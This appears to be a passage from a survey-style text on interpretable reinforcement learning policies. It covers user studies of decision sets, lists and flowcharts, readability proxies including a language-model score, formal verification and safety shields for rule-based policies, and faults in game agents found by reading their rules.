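Ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people read summaries of how a team of agents divides up its tasks. A new type of summary helped them answer questions about coordination, but they showed little preference for it over an older, flowchart-style diagram. People can presumably also like an explanation that they can't use. The participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore had to work out an agent's next move from each explanation, as well as judge whether the explanation was reasonable and helpful.

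### Describing a whole policy

Someone deciding whether to approve a policy needs to know more than its action in one state. They might ask in which states it takes a particular action. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested 47 students from a Stanford data mining course on this kind of question. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing diseases, both learned from the same medical data.

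Ten questions were true-or-false. For example, if a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, can you be certain that the rules assign a diagnosis of lung cancer? Two more questions asked the student to describe in plain language all the patients to whom the rules assign a given disease. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

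| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Description | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Description | Average length | 31 words | 121 words |

The students' mistakes explain the gap. With a list, they often forgot that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. With either format, they sometimes described one rule for a disease and overlooked the others.

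The list was harder even though it was much shorter. The set's 12 rules had about 38 tests in total. The list's 11 rules had an average of 8.5 tests, but that average counts all the tests in earlier rules as part of each later one. If the rules were of similar length, the list contained only about 16 tests. Its readers needed four times as many words as the set's readers to describe a disease correctly.

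Two details weaken the comparison. The times and lengths for descriptions cover only correct answers, and only 17% of answers for the list were correct, so its figures probably rest on fewer than ten answers. The task also suits decision sets, because a correct description of a disease is nearly a copy of the set's rules for it. However, about 9% of cases in this set fell under overlapping rules, where a tie-break decides, so a description can meet the evaluators' standard and still be wrong about some patients.

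The results don't contradict those of Silva and colleagues, whose participants were quick when using a list. A reader can find the action for one state by going down the list and stopping at the first rule that matches. But to describe every state in which the policy takes that action, the reader has to work out which states the earlier rules exclude. A list may therefore be a good format for carrying out a policy but a bad one for deciding whether to approve it.

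### What slows readers down

Some decision sets are harder to follow than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets by hand so that they could change one property at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge to guess. Participants answered three kinds of question: what the rules recommend, whether a given recommendation fits the rules, and whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

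The researchers varied three properties:

- **Size.** A set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion.
- **Combined conditions.** A set used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that came up repeatedly. It either wrote them out each time or defined a name for each and then used the name. In the submarine game from earlier, for instance, a rule could say "if oxygen is low or all divers are on board", or it could say "if it is time to surface" and define that phrase separately.
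- **Repetition.** Each condition appeared in 2 to 5 places.

They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any one question. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
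| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more combined condition | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Naming the combinations instead of writing them out | +7.9 | +13.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one combined condition to five added about 24 seconds. Combined conditions had statistically clear effects in both domains, size had them in only one, and repetition had them in neither.

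The slowdown from naming conditions is surprising because programmers routinely name them to make code easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made it harder to scan the rules for the relevant facts. The result may not extend to names that readers already understand. A doctor knows what "fever" means but would have to look up a risk category that a learning program had invented. Shortening a rule set by inventing such categories may make it slower to use.

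None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. But the analysis left out more than half of the recruits, including everyone who failed the practice questions. The results therefore show what slows down people who can already use a decision set, but not how many people can use one.

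The kind of question people were asked mattered as much as the rules. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether the recommendation would change if one fact changed than to say what the recommendation was, and they made more mistakes. This is a problem for policies because a person who checks one often wants to know what would make it act differently.

### A policy for gathering information

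People can follow a rule correctly and still decide badly, so researchers have to measure the decisions to find out whether rules help. In one study cited by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations from a medical support system made people trust it more but also rely on it too much.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, used a method called AI-Interpret to turn an optimal policy into a flowchart. People then carry out the policy themselves, whereas in most of the work described so far a computer carries it out and people only read it.

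The policy covers how to plan. Someone who chooses an investment could compare the returns, fees and conditions of every product, but at some point the extra information isn't worth the time. A metalevel MDP is a model of this problem:

- A state is what the person currently believes about the options.
- An action is to look up one more piece of information, or to stop and choose.
- Every lookup has a cost.
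- The reward for stopping is the expected value of the best option, given what the person knows by then.

In the experiments, people helped a monkey climb a tree by one of six paths. There are three ways up from the ground. Each passes through one node on the first level and one on the second, then forks into two nodes on the third. Each of the 12 nodes hides a gain or a loss. A player can pay $1 of game money to reveal a node's value, and can keep revealing nodes until ready to choose a path.

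The game had three versions. In the first, node values were between −4 and 4 on the first level, −8 and 8 on the second, and −48 and 48 on the third. The second version reversed this order. In the third, every node was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10.

In the first version, it matters where a player clicks because values vary much more on the third level than on the first. Before any clicks, every path has an expected value of 0. A node on the third level is worth −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability. A player who clicks one takes a path through it if the value is positive and another path, with an expected value of 0, if it is negative. Clicking once and then stopping is therefore worth (24 + 48)/4 − 1 = 17. On the first level, where the values are −4, −2, 2 and 4, it is worth only (2 + 4)/4 − 1 = 0.5.

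The full problem also includes every later click and has more than 16 million belief states. Skirzyński and colleagues solved it exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decisions.

### From recorded clicks to a flowchart

An optimal policy over 16 million states is no use to a player. AI-Interpret looks for a simple formula that performs nearly as well:

1. Run the optimal policy 64 times. For each click, record the node and what the policy knew at the time.
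2. Describe each click by a row of yes-or-no answers to prepared questions, such as whether the node is on the top level.
3. Put similar rows into groups and ignore any group with less than 2.5% of the rows. Score each remaining group by how well a formula can describe it, multiplied by its share of the data.
4. Fit a formula to all the remaining groups and run it to see what it earns.
5. If no formula fits, or the best one earns less than 70% of the optimal return, drop the group with the lowest score and go back to step 4.

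The formula is in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. It takes a situation and a possible click and returns yes or no, whereas the rules in earlier sections name an action. The program fits the formula using the optimal policy's clicks as positive examples and clicks that would have been worse in the same situations as negative ones. A standard tree-learning program separates the two. Each path to a "yes" leaf becomes an AND, and joining these paths with OR gives the formula. The resulting policy picks at random among the clicks that get a "yes" and stops if there are none.

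In step 4, the program tries formulas in which each AND joins up to five tests. Among those that earn about as much as the best one, it keeps the formula with the fewest different tests.

For the first version of the game, the rule is essentially "click nodes on the top level until you find a 48, then stop". No node can be worth more than 48, so further clicks add little. This rule earns 39.2 per round on average, compared with 40.0 for the optimal policy. For the second version, the rule is to reveal every node on the first level and then stop, which earns 28.5 compared with the optimal 30.1. The third version needs a more complicated rule, which alternates between levels and earns only 7.0 compared with 9.3.

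The researchers themselves prepared the vocabulary, which generates 14,206 possible tests, and translated the chosen formulas into plain questions such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?". They also revised the wording after comments from pilot participants.

Dropping groups of clicks was essential for finding rules reliably. Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with two simpler methods in 120 runs. Fitting one formula to all the clicks produced a rule in only 26 runs, and dropping clicks at random produced one in 40. AI-Interpret found a rule in every run. Its rules earned 87% of the optimal return on average, although they were based on only 59% of the recorded decisions. A flowchart of this kind therefore describes only part of what the optimal policy does. It leaves out behavior that is hard to put into words, and the minimum return in step 5 limits how much these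 omissions can reduce the return.

### Four experiments with flowcharts

Each of the first three experiments used one version of the game and compared people with a flowchart to people without one. Everyone played ten test rounds. The researchers recruited 172, 152 and 149 people online. They excluded anyone who never clicked and, in the third experiment, anyone who needed four or more attempts at a quiz.

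The fourth experiment, with 481 participants, used all three versions and compared flowcharts with feedback. After each round, people in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been the best one. If it wasn't, they saw which way they should have gone and had to wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes.

The table gives medians, listing the group without a flowchart first. Scores count only the rewards that people had revealed on their best path, minus the cost of clicking, so lucky guesses don't affect them.

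| Experiment | People analysed | Clicks that fit the flowchart | Score | Average if followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stakes rise | 78 / 79 | 47% / 74% | 33.3 / 36.8 | 39.2 |
| 2: stakes fall | 70 / 76 | 45% / 66% | 22.9 / 24.5 | 28.5 |
| 3: stakes constant | 60 / 59 | 34% / 54% | 4.0 / 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 4: feedback / flowchart | 226 / 214 | 35% / 50% | 14.3 / 20.1 | – |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in scores in the second experiment. In that experiment, the best strategy is to look at the nearest nodes first, which most people tend to do anyway. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern, with flowcharts beating feedback when stakes rose or stayed constant but not when they fell. A readable rule seems to help most when people's own habits are bad and the better rule is simple.

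People didn't follow even the simple rules closely. In the first experiment, 48% of the people given a flowchart matched it on more than 80% of their clicks. In the third, only 25% did, after much more training and in sessions that averaged 51 minutes. People using a formula can therefore earn much less than a computer running it.

The two groups also had different incentives. People with a flowchart received a bonus for following it, while the others received one for their score. The flowchart group's higher agreement therefore shows that people can understand a flowchart when they are paid to follow it, but not that they would choose to follow it. Some of the improvement in scores may also come from paying people to gather information, since clicks that the flowchart recommended increased that group's bonus, while every click reduced the score that determined the other group's bonus. A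 third group, with a flowchart but paid for its score, would have separated the effect of the flowchart from the effect of the bonus.

The feedback in the fourth experiment was also a weak form of teaching. It covered which way to move but not which nodes to click, which was the skill the flowcharts conveyed. Skirzyński and colleagues chose it to resemble how people usually learn from experience. The same group had earlier built tutors that give feedback on the planning itself, and these would have been a stronger comparison. The flowcharts stayed on screen throughout the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have remembered the strategy without them.

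### Measuring readability without people

Studies like these take time and money, so most papers on rule-based policies report a substitute measure. Ringer and Tokic, for example, count a tree's leaves, and acknowledge that only user studies can show which measures track human understanding. Kohler and colleagues used two substitute measures, computing time per action and policy size in bytes, to assess about 40,000 policies copied from neural networks. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks.

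The ranking of policy types depended on the measure. Trees produced actions faster than neural networks, but when policies were compared by size, a compact network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of return and readability for landing a spacecraft, and a tree gave the best balance for Pong, which has 20 features. None of the simple policies reached the target score for Seaquest, which has 180 features.

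Less readable policies didn't always get more reward. In the spacecraft task, simplifying the policy up to a point didn't reduce its reward, and in Pong only fairly simple policies reached the target.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. In the older studies they refer to, people found trees easier to understand than models with equations, and judged models of the same type differently depending on their size. Nobody read the 40,000 policies, so the agreement is only about general tendencies.

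Some of the human results above fit the proxies. Silva and colleagues' participants were faster with a tree or list than with a network, and people followed the longest flowchart least well.

Other results don't fit these proxies. Size in bytes is meant to reflect how hard it is to read an entire policy, which is close to what the students in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study had to do when they described a disease. By the estimate above, the decision list had fewer than half as many tests as the decision set, so it would probably have scored as more readable. Yet 17% of its readers' descriptions were correct, compared with 81% for the set. Similarly, naming a combined condition once and reusing the name shouldn't make a program much longer or slower, and may make it shorter or faster, but it slowed Lage and colleagues' readers by 8 to 13 seconds. Both proxies count operations or characters,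 and neither measures how much a reader has to keep in mind.

Unlike someone using a classifier, a person who carries out a policy by hand has to apply it at every step of a task, so a policy that takes longer to apply each time but finishes the task sooner might be less work overall. Kohler and colleagues also added up computing time over whole runs and found the same trade-offs between readability and return. But they warn that the total depends on how long a run lasts, which in some tasks depends on how well the policy plays.

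### Using language models as readers

A language model can stand in for a human reader more directly. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score called LINT, which measures how well a program survives translation into ordinary language and back:

1. One language model reads the program and explains it in plain words, without going through it line by line.
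2. Another checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first model tries again.
3. A third model writes a new program from the explanation alone. It makes five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The score is how closely the new program's behavior matches the original's.

The method is based on the idea that people probably can't understand a program if nobody can explain it briefly in words. Bashir and colleagues tested this by making programs hard to read. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the method perfectly rebuilt ten ordinary programs, including one that sorts a list and one that plays tic-tac-toe. It failed completely on versions of the same programs that had won a contest for unreadable code.

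They then scored policies for a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. To make these policies harder to read, they added lines of code that do nothing. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search program | 95% | 87% | 73% |
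| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fall as expected, but even the lowest look high because most actions in this game are routine. For the policies written by a search program, a different policy picked at random from the same collection also gave a 73% match. By this measure, the explanations of the most cluttered versions were no more useful than a random choice.

Useless lines are a crude way to make a program unreadable, and no person read any of the programs. The test shows that LINT can detect large differences in clarity, but not whether it would rank two reasonable rule lists as people would. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may have more information about the game than the intended reader, which would make the score too high. For the same reason, scores from different models aren't comparable. A stronger model than GPT-4 might rebuild some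 of the cluttered policies, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to understand. Bashir and colleagues advise against training policies to maximise the score, since the explanations could then become a code that only the models can interpret.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people and a language model scored a chatbot's responses using the same written criteria. Across 400 judgements, the correlation between their scores was 0.497, so the model's scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's. The criteria described what a chatbot's training rewards, and agreement could be better or worse for rules that choose actions. Until someone measures that agreement, language models' verdicts are weak evidence that people can read a policy, including the higher scores that six models gave to ORCAID's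 rules for control tasks.

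## What can be checked once the policy is a set of rules?

A computer can check some properties of a rule-based policy in every possible state, even if people find the rules hard to read. This check, called formal verification, needs a precisely stated property, such as "the tank never overflows", and usually a model of how the environment responds to each action. If the check finishes, it either proves that the property always holds in the model or finds a counterexample, a situation in which the property fails.

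Rules suit this kind of check because each path through a tree or list is a set of inequalities followed by an action. A program adds equations for the action's effects, then searches for values that satisfy both the inequalities and the equations but violate the property.

### A proof for a three-rule controller

Suppose a water tank holds up to 10 units, and a controller acts once a minute:

*If the level is below 3, pump in 2 units; else if the level is above 7, drain 2 units; else do nothing.*

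Rain and household use also change the level by an unpredictable amount d, between −1 and 1. The tank must never run dry or overflow, so the level x has to stay between 0 and 10.

It's easier to prove something slightly stronger: if the level is between 2 and 8 now, it will be between 2 and 8 a minute later. Each rule needs its own check:

| Action | Level before | Level after | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
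| Pump in | 2 to 3 | x + 2 + d | 3 to 6 |
| Do nothing | 3 to 7 | x + d | 2 to 8 |
| Drain | 7 to 8 | x − 2 + d | 4 to 7 |

All three ranges lie between 2 and 8. The same argument applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts in this range never runs dry or overflows. The proof covers every possible value of d, so it holds whatever the probabilities are.

A solver reaches the same conclusion by searching for a counterexample. For the first rule, it looks for values with 2 ≤ x < 3 and −1 ≤ d ≤ 1 that make x + 2 + d less than 2. These values would need x + d < 0, but x + d is at least 1, so none exist. The solver rules out a level above 8 in the same way.

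A policy can be safe even if a proof of its safety fails. If the pump started only below 2.5, the level could fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and the claim about the range from 2 to 8 would be false. The tank would still be safe, because the same argument works for the range from 1.5 to 8. Finding a range that works can be the hard part of the proof.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved about VIPER's trees

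Bastani and colleagues proved properties of trees for two tasks, a simplified version of Pong and balancing a pole on a cart.

In the simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. The goal was to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. As with the tank, the same argument would then apply after each return, so the paddle would never miss.

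The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver then proved that each repaired version never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

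The cart-pole proof is weaker. It shows that a tree keeps the pole up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run, and it uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the neural network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Both still had perfect scores because the score only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore copied a tree from a standard engineering controller and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position, again using an approximation of the motion.

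No model of the Atari version of Pong was available, so it wasn't possible to prove that the tree never loses. The tree's robustness, which is how far the inputs can shift before the action changes, could still be measured. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Robustness doesn't show that an action is good, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust.

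*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise checks from multi-step ones. The robustness check is stepwise because it concerns a single decision. The tank and simplified Pong proofs are multi-step and need a model.

### Proofs that cover more steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked cart-pole trees for up to 200 steps. The program starts with a box that contains every possible starting state, with a range for each feature. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces with one action each, just as the three rules divide the tank's levels. The program moves each piece forward one step, cuts it again where necessary, and repeats. The boxes can be slightly larger than the set of states the policy can reach, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a warning may be a false alarm.

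The researchers selected six policies that scored at least 490 out of 500 in 30 test runs. Three came from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, which trains trees directly. All six passed the check for the first 10 steps, but the program couldn't prove any of them safe for 200, and it verified one for only 27. It sometimes ran out of memory, so a missing proof doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. But the researchers did find real runs in which two of the VIPER trees fail. One of these trees fails from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

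VESPA also uses counterexamples to repair trees. In cart-pole, it starts half of the new training runs from states up to ten steps before a failure. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with ordinary starting states. In the Mountain Car task, the property to prove was that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps.

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Ordinary starts |
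|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain Car: runs ending with a proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

None of the 12 Mountain Car policies had the property before retraining. Ordinary retraining produced much of the improvement on both tasks, but adding counterexamples sped it up. In cart-pole, two rounds of retraining with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. The improvement in cart-pole came with a lower return, probably because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the return is measured over 500 steps. The program produced no proof covering all 200 steps for any cart-pole tree, and most attempts ended because it ran out of memory.

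### Explaining which actions are safe

Another option is to let a neural network choose the actions but block the dangerous ones. A shield does this by listing the permitted actions in each state. The list comes from a formal safety analysis, but it can have hundreds of thousands of entries. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain the list.

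They start with an MDP model and a safety property. The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the property if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′)

Here risk(s′) is the lowest risk of any action in state s′, or 1 if s′ already violates the property. This equation resembles the Bellman equation, with the probability of failure in place of reward, and value iteration can solve it.

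The user sets a limit on risk, which is 7.5% in the paper's version of Frozenlake. Suppose an action leads into a hole 5% of the time and otherwise to a square with a risk of 2%. The action's total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%, so the shield permits it. If that square had a risk of 4%, the total would be 8.8% and the shield would block the action.

The limit divides states into four categories:

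- **Safe:** every action is within the limit.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the limit and others aren't.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the limit, so the shield permits only the least risky.
- **Unsafe:** the violation has already happened.

The explanation has three levels. The first is a decision tree, built in advance, that gives the category of every state. At the second level, each critical or dangerous leaf of that tree has its own tree giving the permitted actions, and a leaf of this second tree can contain several actions. At the third level, if the user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program shows the most likely ways for that action to end in a violation, adding more until their total probability exceeds the limit.

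Rieder and colleagues illustrate this with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third level shows that if the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

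They tested the method on Frozenlake, highway driving and steering an aircraft along a taxiway. These are the sizes for the driving tasks and one version of the taxiing task:

| Task | Shield entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in first tree | Average nodes in second trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
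| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Replacing the list with a single tree accounts for most of the reduction. Splitting that tree into levels helps most when speed can vary, but some of the resulting trees are much larger than average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes. The small trees also depend on features that the researchers defined by hand, such as the distance that would remain after braking. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study for future work.

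The network's choice among the permitted actions remains unexplained, as with Emunds and colleagues' loose rules. The risk limit applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. An agent that takes a 5% risk 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one failure. This problem doesn't arise in the driving and taxiing tasks, where the limit is zero.

### Faults found by reading the rules

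Verification checks only the properties that someone has thought to specify. Reading the rules can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a fault in an agent that plays Pong. The agent lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER copies it into a decision tree. The tree chose moves by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

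This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. The correlation between their heights was 99.6%, so the opponent's paddle was almost as good a guide as the ball. To confirm the fault, the researchers hid the opponent without stopping it from playing. The agent's score fell to about that of a random player. Neural networks trained on the screen image failed too. Maps showing which parts of the image influenced them had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which did not reveal the problem.

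Removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects and retraining the agent corrected the problem. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before.

Marton and colleagues found a similar fault in a SYMPOL tree. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained only rules for following the wall and not stepping into lava, and none for looking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it. The retrained agent solved the changed grids.

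Sometimes the fault is in the reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' agent learned to stay there and punch. When they added a reward for getting closer to the child, the agent completed the level. A proof that the original policy was optimal would not have revealed this fault, because optimality is defined by the reward. The cruise control bug that Ashok and colleagues found by reading a tree was similar, except that the error was in the model of the car.

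These cases show that reading rules can reveal real faults, but not how often reading them does so. The researchers were experts reading their own systems, and the lava grid was designed to test for this kind of mistake. Nobody measured how many faults such readers miss. In both the Pong and lava cases, the researchers also ran the agent in a changed environment to confirm what they had read in the rules.

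### What a proof depends on

Deciding what to prove can be difficult. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a spacecraft close to the ground would ever fire its engine to push itself downwards. Ruling that out removes only one way to crash, and they describe choosing a set of checks that covers every risk as an open problem.

The property and the model also have to be written correctly. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer of the VIPER paper pointed out that the paper's formula for the ball's movement seemed to be true however the ball moved. A solver using that formula would have found false counterexamples, so the successful proofs presumably used a correct version. Other mistakes could produce a false proof.

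Even a correct proof applies only to the modelled environment. If household use could take 4 units from the tank in a minute, a tank with 3 units could run dry, although the proof would still be valid for smaller changes. In Rieder and colleagues' three-lane driving task, the car similarly crashed a few times during training despite a risk limit of zero, because the model didn't match the simulator exactly.

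The features also have to measure what their names describe. If the tank's gauge reads 3 units too high, the pump never starts, because the reading never falls below 3, even when the tank is empty. The rules and the proof look the same as before. Delfosse and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking object positions from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate. They also trained agents with 5% of objects missing and small errors in position, and only the Kangaroo agent did noticeably worse. But they used neural networks for this test, so it doesn't show how well the trees would perform under the same conditions.

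If a feature has no clear meaning, like F13 in the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, a proof about it doesn't help anyone decide whether the policy is safe.

A proof about a tree doesn't apply to the neural network the tree was copied from. Suppose a network agrees with the tank rules at 99% of levels, but pumps water in when the level is 7.9. The level could then reach 10.9, and the tank would overflow despite the proof. The network also may not have the tree's faults. Bastani and colleagues tested their Pong counterexample on the original network and found that it didn't have that fault, though they couldn't tell whether it had others. The proof covers the system in use only if the verified tree chooses the actions.

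## Does a readable policy show how the solver reached it?

Someone can read every line of a rule-based policy, and even prove that it is safe, without learning where the rules came from. There are three separate things to ask about a policy:

- What does it do in each state?
- Why is that a good action, given the rewards and the way the environment behaves?
- How did the solver work it out?

A rule list shows only what the policy does. It leaves out the solver's steps, as well as the rewards and transition probabilities that determine whether an action is good or bad.

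### One rule with two justifications

Suppose someone receives the policy "always R" for the two-route example, with no other information. In earlier sections the right route paid 9 and the left route paid 10, so "always R" was only the best rule without any tests. If the right route paid 11, "always R" would earn as much from the start as any policy could. The policy reads the same either way, but the reasons for it differ:

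| | Right route pays 11 | Right route pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that the solver may choose | All | Only rules without tests |
| Return of "always R" | 11 | 9 |
| Best return of any policy | 11 | 10 |
| Reason not to start with L | The left route pays only 10 | "Always L" earns 0 |
| Gain from allowing one test | None | 1 |
| "Always R" remains the solver's best choice while the right route pays more than | 10 | 0 |

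The last two rows matter to anyone who has to approve or maintain the policy. If the right route has a reward of 9, it's worth asking for a slightly longer rule. If it has a reward of 11, a longer rule gains nothing, but a fall in the reward to 9.50 would be a reason to change the policy. The reader can't tell from "Always R" which of these cases applies.

The rule doesn't show how the solver reached it either. With 9 on the right, VIPER, OMDT and dtPaynt use different methods but all return "always R", and a coin toss would return it half the time.

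However, a person who has the model can check whether the rule is good without knowing which of these methods produced it. They only need to work out that "always R" earns 9 and "always L" earns 0.

### How researchers draw the line

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that uses a model to work out sequences of actions, have drawn these distinctions most explicitly. *Explainable Planning* (2017) separates making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) contrasts explaining how a program decides, which depends on its algorithm, with explaining why a decision is right, which can rely on the program's knowledge of the problem instead.

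Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, describe a planning algorithm as a function:

(problem, required property) → plan or policy

The required property might be that the plan is optimal, or just that it works. In the table above, the two columns have different rewards and different required properties, but the function returns "always R" for both. The policy alone is therefore not enough to identify the problem, let alone the algorithm.

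Explanations of the algorithm mainly help its developers, who can use a display of the search tree, for example, to find a bug. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, end users usually care more about explanations based on the problem, which work for any algorithm because anyone with the model can check a solution's properties directly. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that most research in the field explains the problem rather than the algorithm.

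A user might need such an explanation because the calculation is too long to do by hand. But a user can also disagree with a policy because they have a different problem in mind. Suppose the right route has a reward of 11 in the model, but a supervisor believes the reward is 9 and so thinks the agent should start with L. Telling the supervisor that the reward is 11 would settle the matter more directly than a full record of the solver's steps. Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation model reconciliation. Programs that do it search for a small correction to the user's model of the problem that makes the policy's merits clear.

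Surveys of reinforcement learning divide the subject differently. Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treat interpretability as a property of a model and explainability as something people do afterwards, usually with a second model that stands in for the first. They divide interpretable reinforcement learning into three parts:

- **Inputs:** whether people can understand the information the agent receives.
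- **Models:** whether people can understand the transitions and the rewards or preferences.
- **Decision-making:** whether people can understand the policy or the value function.

A rule list makes the policy readable, though its tests are only as clear as the inputs they use. Readable transitions and rewards would help show why an action is good. None of these shows how the solver reached the policy. Glanois and colleagues use "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the learning algorithm's properties, such as whether it converges, are well understood. They call it important but set it aside because their survey is about trained models.

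*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. Training is not one of these categories, but the survey mentions another scheme with a category for the experiences and parts of the MDP that led to the agent's behaviour.

The same survey describes building interpretable policies as "making the agent's decision-making transparent". This is accurate if it means that a reader can follow the path from a state to an action in the policy that actually runs. Following that path doesn't show the reader why the action is good or how the solver found it.

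The survey lists 54 works on policies that are readable in themselves and 34 on surrogates, which imitate an opaque policy. VIPER's trees and Skirzyński and colleagues' flowcharts count as surrogates because each starts from a policy that people can't read. But the trees can replace the neural network they were copied from, and people follow the flowcharts themselves. Rules are therefore called surrogates because of where they came from, whether or not they control anything.

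The philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity comes closer to separating the solver from the policy. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses it to describe medical systems. A system has inference opacity if experts can't tell by inspection why an input leads to a given output. It has training opacity if they can't tell how the training data led to the system's parameters. A short rule list trained by reinforcement learning can have training opacity without inference opacity.

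The distinction between understanding the solver and understanding how the policy chooses an action is clearest when training ends before the policy is used. Some solvers, such as those in chess programs, run a new search before every move, so understanding the choice of move means understanding the solver.

*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) uses "interpretable" in another sense, to mean that an onlooker can tell from the agent's movements what it is trying to do. An agent could behave this way even if nobody could read its policy.

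### What a proof of optimality adds

Vos and Verwer claim that OMDT offers algorithmic transparency as well as readable trees, since users can trust it to produce trees with qualities such as global optimality. This fits Lipton's use of the term, but a reason to trust the tree doesn't explain how the solver found it.

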